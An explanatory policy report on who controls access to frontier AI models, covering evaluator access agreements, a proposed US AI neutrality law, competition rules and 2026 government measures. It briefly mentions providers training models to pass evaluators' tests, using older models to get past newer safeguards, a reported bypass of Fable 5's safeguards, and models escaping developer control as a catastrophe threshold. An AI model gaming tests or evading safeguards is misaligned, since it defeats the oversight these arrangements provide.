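Assessors may see OpenAI's unreleased models, source code and training data if their task requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But they can't read its internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

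The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Judging by the published terms, Anthropic gives METR access that is much closer to an employee's than anything OpenAI has granted.

### Could deep access leak secrets?

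An evaluator who knows how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival, and one who knows how its filters work could help someone bypass them. The usual precaution is to keep the work on the provider's premises and computers. METR's team at Anthropic uses company equipment, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

Companies have also discussed having staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and few organizations do this work, so exclusive assignments would leave some laboratories without experienced evaluators.

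Redaction is harder to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A list of the behaviours a company rewards in training, for example, could help a competitor and also explain why a model lies. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo describe how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers can tell that evidence is missing, but they can't judge it for themselves. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

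Harrington and Vermeulen propose that an independent intermediary run a research access programme, so that providers no longer choose who examines their models. EU law already has a similar arrangement for data from very large online platforms, where national regulators decide which researchers qualify. An intermediary for AI models would need enough expertise to judge the projects and enough money to remain independent of the companies. It would also be another organization that could leak the companies' secrets.

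Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a provider that sees them can train its next model to pass. In a Google DeepMind pilot described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Its researchers expect this secrecy to matter most for security tests and tests by governments. But a provider that can't read the prompts can't check them for misuse, so it has to be more confident in the evaluator before the test begins.

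## Should the law make providers serve developers on equal terms?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided which evaluators to admit and what they could see. They have much the same freedom in dealing with developers, limited mainly by the contracts they sign. A neutrality rule would reduce that freedom by requiring a provider to serve similarly situated customers, and its own products, on equal terms.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, contains the most detailed proposal. It includes sample text for a US federal law, with a main clause modelled on the duty that Congress placed on telephone companies in 1934. English courts had applied a similar duty to inns as early as the fourteenth century, and Congress had applied one to railways in 1887.

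### What the proposed law would require

The main clause prohibits "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers. It covers what a provider charges, including discounts and free trials, and the service it gives, including speed, rate limits, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can use. A provider could still sell a fast service and a slow one at different prices, as long as comparable customers could buy either.

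Suppose two firms make software for lawyers and buy about the same number of tokens each month. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in one of them, Harvey. If the law required equal terms, OpenAI would need a reason other than the investment to give Harvey a new model a month before its competitor. OpenAI could probably justify different terms for a hospital that bought ten times as many tokens and needed special data protection.

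The clause also covers customers that the provider owns or operates. Ramzanali and Rajan want this to include a provider's own uses of its model, but their text doesn't define "customer". Claude Code, for example, is an Anthropic product and has no contract with the company. A court that read "customer" narrowly would therefore exclude the coding tools and agents behind most of the disputes so far.

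The text then bans five specific practices.

| Banned practice | Example |
|---|---|
| Bundling a model with a product that isn't needed to provide it | Selling access to a model together with an office program |
| Favouring affiliates when computing capacity is short | Slowing an independent coding tool to keep the provider's own tool fast |
| Charging for switching models or using several at once | A surcharge for products that also offer a competitor's model |
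| Using a developer's confidential business information to compete with it | Studying a product's traffic to decide which features to copy |
| Making access depend on any of these practices | Refusing a developer who won't take the bundle |

Some of these bans are broader than their purpose requires. The ban on bundles applies even if the provider also sells the model separately. Read literally, it would outlaw a Claude subscription that includes Claude Code.

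The ban on fees for using several models doesn't cover other practices that discourage developers from doing so. Suppose a provider takes 20 percent off the whole bill of anyone who spends at least $100,000 a month. A developer with a bill of $120,000 pays $96,000. If the developer moves half the work to another company with the same list prices and no discount, the total rises to $120,000. The provider has charged no fee, but using two models costs $24,000 a month more. A court would have to decide whether the discount was unreasonable under the main clause. Encrypted reasoning and memory also make switching harder, and they aren't fees either.

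A provider that stores customers' requests so it can check them for misuse can also learn which products are succeeding and how they work. Under the proposed ban on using confidential information, it could keep monitoring but could not use what it learned to build a competing product.

Finally, a provider would have to publish its prices and its policies on denying service and on quality, including whose requests it serves first. It would not have to give a customer notice, explain an individual decision or hear an appeal. Anthropic's one-day warning to OpenClaw's users could therefore have been lawful if the underlying policy was public and reasonable.

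A rule requiring equal terms also wouldn't guarantee developers access to more functions. OpenAI could still close fine-tuning to every customer, and a provider accused of favouring its own product could comply by removing the disputed function from that product rather than offering it to developers. The rule would mainly help developers get functions that the provider already uses itself.

### Can a provider still refuse a dangerous customer?

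Ramzanali and Rajan write that the rule should have exceptions for unlawful activity, the AI efforts of adversarial nations, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. They also accept that a provider may have good reason to turn away terrorists or slow down spammers. However, their sample text doesn't provide the exception for misuse.

The exceptions all begin with "Nothing in this section shall be construed to require a covered entity to". The first two make sense after those words, since they cover providing access to companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on certain government lists, and obstructing compliance with the law. The third is to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", and it also covers work on security breaches. After the same opening, it means that the law does not require a provider to protect anyone from misuse.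 What a provider needs instead is permission to refuse or limit service to prevent misuse.

This is presumably a drafting mistake. Under the main clause, a provider could still argue that refusing a ransomware gang is neither unjust nor unreasonable and that the gang is not in the same situation as an honest customer, and a court would very likely agree.

The defence is weaker in doubtful cases, which are more common than clear ones. A security researcher and a criminal may send the same request, and a provider that blocks both treats an honest customer worse than that customer's competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that Congress could let state attorneys general and private parties enforce the law. Any customer whom a filter wrongly blocked might then have a claim. Providers might respond by loosening their filters or, as the rule allows, by withdrawing the function from everyone.

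The five specific bans create a further difficulty because most of them don't contain the word "unreasonable". For instance, a provider short of computing capacity might want to reserve a risky model for its own closely monitored product, but the ban on favouring affiliates has no qualification that would let the provider argue that this was safer.

A repaired exception could allow a provider to refuse, limit or suspend service when it has reasonable grounds to think this will prevent misuse, provided it holds its own products to the same standard. Courts would still have to decide what counts as reasonable grounds.

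### Four cases under the proposed text

Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's Claude capacity over a reported sale to OpenAI but kept supplying Windsurf's competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their rule would have prevented this, and they are probably right. Windsurf and Cursor made similar products and bought the same models, and the rule has no exception for customers that a rival may acquire. If Anthropic had claimed a shortage of capacity, the rule would have barred it from putting Claude Code first. Its best argument would have been that a company about to join OpenAI is in a different situation from an independent one. That might persuade a court after a sale, but probably not when the only evidence was press reports. A ruling would also have had to come very quickly to help Windsurf, which had Claude back within weeks.

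OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought it is harder to judge. OpenAI said it could not trust an owner whose businesses had broken its terms before. A customer with such an owner may well not be similarly situated to other customers, and protecting a contract is a more reasonable motive than hurting a competitor. But OpenAI did not publicly accuse Cursor itself of breaking the terms, and SpaceX also sells competing models. OpenAI later accepted stronger contractual protections instead of a cutoff, which suggests that a milder measure was available from the start. OpenAI could answer that SpaceX agreed only because it faced a cutoff. The text doesn't specify which side would have to prove its case.

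The purchase also creates a conflict of interest in the other direction. Before the sale, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) warned in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit would have reason to favour each other. The proposed law would oblige SpaceX to offer its Grok models to Cursor's competitors on equal terms. It would not clearly stop Cursor from giving Grok the best place in its model menu, because the law's main duty concerns how a provider treats its model's buyers.

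A verified access programme treats customers differently on purpose. The main clause lists "version availability" among the practices it covers, so a developer who could not get Claude Mythos 5.1 would have grounds to ask why. Anthropic could reply that customers who have passed its checks pose less risk and so are in a different situation. That argument should succeed as long as the checks concern risk. It would be less convincing if Anthropic turned down a small firm with good security because it had no account manager to vouch for it.

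Anthropic's own security product uses Mythos 5.1. If that product counts as a customer, Anthropic would have to judge it and competing products by the same criteria, and could not approve its own automatically.

The last case is an American laboratory that a provider suspects of distillation. The exception for foreign adversaries would let Anthropic refuse a laboratory based in China, but not one in California. If the American laboratory used false names, its conduct would be deceptive, but the faulty misuse exception would not allow the provider to act on it. If the laboratory used its real name and paid its bills, the provider would have to rely on the main clause. It could argue that a customer who trains a competing model on the answers is not comparable to one who doesn't.

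That argument is reasonable where the evidence is good. Where the provider has only a suspicion, a neutrality rule would probably push it towards terms that apply equally to everyone, such as volume limits and a ban on training with outputs. The rule would also call into question broader terms that ban building any competing product, since a provider could use them to shut out independent coding tools.

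### How much market power do the providers have?

Lawmakers usually impose such duties on businesses that customers can't easily avoid. A farmer in 1887 might have had only one railway within reach, but a developer can call several models from one program. The case for a neutrality rule therefore depends on how good the alternatives are.

Ramzanali and Rajan rely on estimates from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo divided spending on model APIs in 2025 as follows: Anthropic 40 percent, OpenAI 27 percent, Google 21 percent and Meta 8 percent. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the shares:

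40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 2,834.

The companies that make up the remaining 4 percent would add at most 16 points. The total is well above 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated.

However, OpenAI's share of the market fell from half at the end of 2023 to about a quarter two years later. The market stayed concentrated, but Anthropic, which had been far behind, took the lead. Menlo has an interest in showing Anthropic ahead, so the exact shares warrant some caution. They also describe the whole market and may not reflect a particular developer's usage. Cursor's co-founder, for example, put OpenAI's share of his product's traffic at about 5 percent.

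The total size of the market is also uncertain. Ramzanali and Rajan value it at $37 billion in 2025, and Ramzanali and Wheeler also describe that sum as payments for access to models. The figure comes from Menlo's annual report on generative AI in businesses, and it appears to cover all business spending on generative AI, including finished applications. A footnote in *AI Neutrality* gives Menlo's separate estimate for APIs as $8.4 billion, less than a quarter as much. The footnote assigns this amount to the first quarter of 2025, but it is more likely a yearly rate than three months' spending. If it did cover only three months, a full year would come to about $34 billion, close to the $37 billion figure.

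Suppliers can be powerful even in a smaller market. Ramzanali and Wheeler point out that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, were built around AI, and that nearly all of these depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But a start-up may still be able to switch from any one of the three to another.

Windsurf's experience is the best evidence for both sides. By November 2025 it offered more than 20 models, so losing one supplier did not put it out of business. But when it lost most of its Claude capacity, some of its users left for competitors that still had Claude. The provider of the model that customers want most can therefore seriously harm a developer without having a monopoly.

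Critics of regulation reply that a leading provider that abuses its position will soon lose it to a rival with a better model. Ramzanali and Rajan fear a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for the few months after a major release. A start-up with enough money for three months gains little if a rival provider catches up with the leader in six. The serial monopoly argument is a good answer to the critics where one model is clearly ahead and customers insist on it.

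They also argue that early leads can turn into lasting control, but by their own figures OpenAI had the first lead and lost it. They add that models may become able to improve themselves, which could let one company stay ahead permanently. That would strengthen the case for a rule, but it is a prediction about a future market.

If market power is the reason for the rule, the text should apply only to companies that have it. Instead it covers anyone who offers a foundation model, whatever their size. The definition includes any AI component that uses computation or statistics to produce outputs from inputs, so a small company that sells a spam filter would have to publish its policies and avoid bundling. Ramzanali and Rajan rejected having regulators first designate large platforms. Designation takes time and invites lawsuits, but a revenue threshold would exempt small firms without a decision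 about each company.

### Capacity, investment and pretexts

When a provider has too little computing capacity, some users have to wait. Suppose it can supply 100 units, its own products need 60 and outside developers need 90. If it serves its own products first, outside developers get 40 units, or 44 percent of what they need. If it cuts everyone by the same proportion, its own products get 40 units and outside developers get 60, which is 67 percent of what each group needs. The proposed ban on favouring affiliates would require something like this proportional cut.

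The provider could object that its own subscribers have paid too and will be angry if their service slows down. But outside developers' customers are in the same position, and they may not know why the product they use has become slow. Publishing the order of priority would at least let developers plan for shortages.

The provider could also raise prices until demand matched supply. The rule would allow this if everyone faced the same increase, but the increase would affect independent developers more than the provider. If the price rose by $15 per million tokens, an independent coding tool that used 10 million tokens per customer each month would pay $150 more per customer each month. The provider's own tool would be charged the same amount, but the money would stay inside the company. Telephone regulators have dealt with this by requiring separate accounts or controlling prices. Ramzanali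 and Rajan propose neither, so a provider could comply with their rule and still drive a competitor out of the market.

Another objection is that equal terms could reduce investment, because a company may spend more on a model if it expects its own applications to benefit first. Suppose a model costs $1 billion and would earn $700 million through the provider's applications and $400 million through the API. Equal terms help competitors, which reduces the provider's application revenue to $500 million. If API revenue then rises to $550 million, the model still earns more than it costs. If it rises only to $450 million, the model loses $50 million, and a company that expected this would not build it.

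Supporters can reply that the rule leaves the provider free to set its prices, and that a growing number of independent applications would buy more tokens. Benzell and colleagues found that companies that opened web APIs became more valuable, which fits this reply. But those companies chose to open their APIs, presumably because they expected to gain, so we can't use their results to predict what would happen to a company that the law compels to open its API.

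Providers could use even a repaired misuse exception as a pretext. A provider that wants to hurt a competitor can claim that the competitor's customers are dangerous and keep the evidence secret on the ground that publishing it would help attackers. An exception that is too wide will defeat the equal-terms rule, but one that is too narrow will make providers hesitate to act against real threats.

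Courts could check whether the provider still offered the same capability by other routes, as Anthropic did when it let OpenClaw's users continue at a higher price. If it did, and it cites safety, it would have to explain why those routes are safer. It may answer that it can monitor its own product more closely, a claim that a competitor will find hard to disprove.

### What competition authorities have done

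The European Union already has a law that resembles a neutrality rule. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers, run certain services. Among other things, they must let competitors' products work with their operating systems. The DMA covers only listed categories of service, such as search engines, browsers and app stores. As the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) explains, a standalone AI service that fits none of these categories falls outside the DMA, however large it becomes. By April 2026 the European Commission had designated seven gatekeepers with 23 services between them. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. Google was, but not for selling access to its Gemini models.

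The European Commission consulted on whether to change this, and its staff paper sorts the answers into three groups. Many respondents wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules. A large number wanted to extend the law, for example with a new category for AI models and chatbots or a duty to share chat histories. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers and their affiliates, said that competition in AI was strong and that regulation would be premature.

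The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published on 28 April, concluded that the DMA did not need amending. But the Commission said it would examine whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, a category already in the law, and whether to update the duties that apply to AI. The Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, confirms that the Commission may still make targeted changes. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe the review's conclusion as a decision not to extend the DMA to generative AI, which makes it sound more final than it was. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called the review a missed opportunity.

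Designation as a virtual assistant would fit ChatGPT better than OpenAI's API. It might help a company that wants its product to work with ChatGPT, but it would not obviously give the developer of a coding tool the right to buy access to GPT-6 on the same terms as Codex. The Commission would probably need a new category to establish that right, which requires a market investigation first.

Some European measures affect model access indirectly. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings on how Google must share its search data and let other companies' AI services work with Android. It has also investigated whether to designate the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, through which many developers buy models. Late in the year, The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* reported that people familiar with the case expected the Commission to designate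 both companies, although the Commission said it had made no final decision. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reported that a decision was weeks away. Designation would limit how far a cloud company can favour its own services, but it would not oblige OpenAI to supply any particular developer.

ChatGPT came under stricter European rules in August 2026 through a different law, the Digital Services Act. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* explains that OpenAI must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors. These duties don't concern the terms on which OpenAI sells its models.

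Ordinary competition law can reach conduct that the DMA doesn't cover. In the clearest AI case, AI companies were the ones asking for access. Meta had barred other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, and on 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered it to let them back in free of charge until the investigation was over (Digital Journal, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). Meta had five days to comply and said it would appeal (Stan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*, 2026). It could be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

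The order shows that an authority can force a company to supply its competitors before the investigation is finished. But it came six months after the case opened, far longer than Windsurf's dispute lasted. WhatsApp is also harder to replace than most AI models, because a business can't move all its customers to another messaging service. The Commission would have to show that a model provider had comparable power.

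In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 that a few companies might come to dominate foundation models. Britain has since brought in its own digital markets law, which lets the authority set rules for companies it designates as having lasting power in a particular activity. Like the DMA, the law gives developers no general right to equal access. The authority could designate a model provider only after an investigation, and the provider could argue that the leading companies change too quickly for its power to be lasting.

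In a 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that one cloud company had put a start-up's supply of advanced chips behind that of its partner, a large model developer. Ramzanali and Rajan want to ban this kind of favouritism, though this case concerned chips. They write that no current law stops OpenAI from favouring a start-up it has invested in.

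American courts rarely order a company to deal with a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist can generally choose its customers, with narrow exceptions. A developer that lost access to a model would have to prove that the provider has monopoly power and that one of those exceptions applies. Providers' market shares make monopoly power difficult to prove.

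Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a new statute to the three other routes they consider. They expect a Federal Trade Commission rule against unfair competition to end in court, neutrality remedies in antitrust lawsuits to proceed one company at a time, and voluntary commitments by providers to fail without political pressure. The history of net neutrality, the rule that broadband companies must treat internet traffic equally, supports their choice. They cite the Federal Communications Commission's 2024 version as a precedent, but a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025 because the agency lacked the authority to impose it. In May 2026 Ramzanali and Wheeler, a former chairman of that agency, were still urging Congress and the states to pass a neutrality law for AI models.

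## Who should decide who may use the most dangerous capabilities?

Even if a neutrality law had a working exception for misuse, someone would still have to judge which customers are dangerous. In 2026 the provider usually made that judgement, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their verified access programmes. In June the US government began to take part too. Some proposals would give the job to a regulator or an independent body.

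Whoever decides may admit an attacker or turn away an honest applicant. In their 2024 position paper, Kembery and colleagues argue that too little and too much caution both do harm. Loose access might let attackers use an unprotected older model to get past a newer one's safeguards. Tight access leaves useful products unbuilt and delays safety research, perhaps in the years when models are still weak enough to study at low risk. It can also hurt some groups more than others. For example, people whose language a model handles badly may need fine-tuning that English speakers can do without.

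They don't estimate which harm is larger, but they doubt that companies will strike the right balance unprompted, because caution may conflict with a company's duties to its shareholders.

### How the decision-maker's interests affect the answer

Suppose that access is worth B if the applicant is honest, that a malicious applicant would do harm H, and that the chance of malice is q. Admitting the applicant does more good than harm on average if

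(1 − q) × B > q × H, which means q < B / (B + H).

If, for illustration, B is $50,000 and H is $50 million, the decision-maker should admit anyone whose chance of being malicious is below about 1 in 1,000.

A provider that considers only its own finances will set a different limit. If it earns $5,000 from an honest customer and would bear $500,000 of the harm, the same formula gives a limit of about 1 in 100, so it admits people it should refuse. An official might take the full blame for an attack but get little credit for useful work. If the official values that credit at $500, the limit is about 1 in 100,000, and the official refuses many honest applicants.

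Making the provider pay for all the harm would make it too cautious. The highest risk of misuse it would accept would fall to about 1 in 10,000, because it would still count only its own $5,000 gain, not the customer's. The formula also assumes that the decision-maker weighs only these gains and harms, but a provider may refuse a harmless customer because it is a competitor, and an official may approve a risky one because it is an ally.

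### The provider, the state or an independent body

A provider knows its model well, sees how customers use it and can act within minutes. But it competes with some of the applicants, as Anthropic does in security software.

Governments have intelligence about hostile groups that no company has, and lawmakers can set criteria in public. An independent body would have no model to sell and could serve many providers, like the shared hosting organization that Shevlane proposed. It would need money, experts and the legal authority to stop providers from ignoring its decisions.

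| | Provider | State | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | The provider, which can change them | Lawmakers or an agency | The body itself, within any limits set by law |
| Who checks applicants? | The provider's staff and automated checks | An agency, probably using the provider's records | The body or evaluators it accredits |
| Who hears appeals? | The provider, if it offers an appeal | A court, if the applicant has a right to sue | A separate panel, if the founders create one |
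| Who pays for mistakes? | Mainly the people harmed, unless a court holds the provider liable | Mainly the people harmed, unless a law grants compensation | The same, unless the founders require insurance or a fund |

Proposals rarely deal with the last question. Kembery and colleagues touch on it when they suggest that governments consider how to help people who lose access, whom they call "victims of access retraction".

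### A proposal for access tiers

The fullest recent plan for taking these decisions away from providers comes from Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, written for the SAFE AI Foundation. They would sort AI systems into three tiers:

1. AI for Learning has deliberately limited abilities. Anyone can use it, even anonymously.
2. AI for Exploration serves researchers and businesses, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as the system becomes more capable.
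3. Frontier AI is only for vetted organizations and purposes. The operator records all use, and nobody publishes the weights.

A system gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its purpose and safety record (S). Its tier is the highest of the four:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}.

A single high score is therefore enough to put a system in the top tier. A coding agent of moderate ability that works for hours with authority to act on outside systems might score 2 for capability, but Toh and Jain would score it closer to 3 for autonomy. A freelance programmer could then lose access to a tool that anyone can buy today, unless the regulator also vetted individuals.

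Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes or similar bodies to assign the tiers. Developers would declare what a system is for and submit evidence that it is safe, and the institute would audit both. An international body would publish common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet. But the task force doesn't decide who may go online, so it is a poor model for choosing among applicants, which is the harder part of the job.

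They also describe how a regulator would set the breadth of access X, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the system). It would choose the widest access that keeps the expected risk R within a limit:

B = max{X : R ≤ R_max}.

Toh and Jain give no values for the risk or the limit, and the formula leaves out the benefits of access. If a model would help a hundred hospitals repair their software but carried a risk slightly above the limit, the regulator would have to restrict it. Unless R covers only marginal risk, the regulator would also count harm that attackers could do with another model.

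Nobody has tried Toh and Jain's scheme, and they don't say how a rejected applicant could appeal or who would bear the losses from a wrong decision. They accept that it would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and that some developers and countries would publish the weights of powerful models anyway.

### The US order on testing before release

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

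A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. Under the order's wording, this period comes before any outside partner gets the model, though news reports often described it as a month before public release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that companies had asked for 14 days.

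Companies can decline to take part, and the order expressly does not authorize a compulsory licence. It also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so if the government and OpenAI leave a security firm off the list of partners, the firm can't use the order to demand a reason. Smaller organizations may get some help, because the order directs officials to make such models available, where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

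### Customers approved one by one

The government went beyond voluntary testing within two weeks. On 12 June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of such controls. The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by law, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

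OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 organizations. Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to start with a small group. In a memo to staff seen by The Information's sources, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

Others described the arrangement more mildly. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report OpenAI's explanation that it shared names and the government gave feedback. When the limits ended in early July, a White House official denied having given clearance, saying OpenAI had never needed any, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Both versions may be accurate. No published rule required OpenAI to wait, but Anthropic's best models were offline by government order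 that same month, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers and defenders. The preview lasted less than two weeks, so the delay probably did most customers little harm. The secrecy is a more lasting problem. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the names or even the types of the 20 organizations, so outsiders can't check whether the government chose them for their security work or for their connections.

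Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan also cite critics who point out that the government published no criteria and offered no way to appeal.

### The bills in Congress

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington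 block?* reports.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar worked on a separate bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), people involved in the talks told Reuters that the bill would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and let companies challenge such a decision in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

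Anthropic then offered lawmakers its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only the Commerce Department could request a model's suspension, which only a federal judge in Washington could order. The judge would have to find a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

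The June suspension would probably have failed that test. According to Anthropic, the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards revealed only flaws that other models could also find. Anthropic would therefore have benefited from its own bill, although the requirement for a judge would protect its competitors too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

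As reported, the powers in these drafts concern whether a model may be released or stay in use, so the provider would still choose its customers. The Senate draft gives the right to go to court to the company whose model the government blocks, so a start-up that depends on the model would have to rely on the provider to sue.

None of these proposals had become law by December. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act in November that would leave stricter state laws in force, but had not released the full text by the end of the month. On 4 December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026) found no clear consensus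 on what a final law should contain.

Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). To override a Trump veto, they would need votes from up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support for safety rules in both parties but warns that divided government makes the rules' scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

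### What European law requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act already requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to developers who build the model into their own systems. The documentation must explain what the model can and can't do, and help those developers meet their own legal duties. Article 53 does not require the provider to sell them access. If a provider withholds the documentation, a developer can complain to the Commission's AI Office under Article 89.

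Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also gives the provider procedural rights that Anthropic lacked in June. The Commission must normally state its grounds and give the provider at least ten working days to reply, though it can act sooner in an emergency. Only the provider has these rights, so a developer whose supplier leaves the European market gets no hearing about its own losses.

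| Measure | Effect on access | Status in December 2026 | Binding on providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June | Government testing before partners get a model, and a joint choice of partners | In force | No |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No access for foreign nationals | Lifted on 30 June | Yes, while they lasted |
| Preview of GPT-5.6 | About 20 organizations approved first | Over since early July | No published legal duty |
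| FRONTIER Act (House) | Audits and a power to halt deployment | Not passed, under revision | No |
| Senate draft | A power to block models, with a challenge in court | Not passed | No |
| EU AI Act | Documentation for developers, and a power to restrict or withdraw models | In force, with Commission enforcement since August | Yes |

### Favouritism and self-interest

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the June order as a step in the right direction but objected to how much discretion it gives the NSA's director. He called this a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government punish companies it is in conflict with, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. The government was already in conflict with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier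 models* reports that the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk and that Anthropic had sued to overturn the label.

The events of June don't clearly show that the government favoured anyone. On the day OpenAI's preview began, the government allowed roughly 100 companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, about five times as many as could use GPT-5.6. But it had also forced Anthropic, and not OpenAI, to withdraw its models entirely. There could be good security reasons for each decision. Without published criteria, officials can't prove that they acted fairly, and it is hard for anyone else to detect favouritism.

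Providers have their own conflicts of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI have both cut off competitors for commercial reasons, and a provider could call such a decision a safety measure. A customer refused by one provider can at least try another, but a government could shut that customer out of every American model.

The number of decision-makers also affects how many attackers gain access and how many honest applicants are left without it. Suppose three providers offer equally capable models, and each wrongly admits 10 percent of attackers and wrongly refuses 10 percent of honest applicants. If their mistakes are independent, an attacker who applies to all three has a 27 percent chance of being admitted by at least one (1 − 0.9³), while an honest applicant who does the same has a 0.1 percent chance of being refused by all three (0.1³). With a single, equally accurate decision-maker, both figures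 are 10 percent. Centralizing the decision therefore stops attackers from seeking out the most careless provider, but it also leaves more honest applicants without access.

An independent body would have the same effect if every provider had to follow its decisions. It could also develop interests of its own. In Anthropic's draft bill, providers pay the evaluators who assess them. The payment can't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again may still hesitate to deliver bad news.

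### Would reasons, a deadline and an appeal be enough?

Whether a provider or an agency decides who may use the most dangerous capabilities, lawmakers could require it to give reasons, decide by a set date and allow appeals to someone else.

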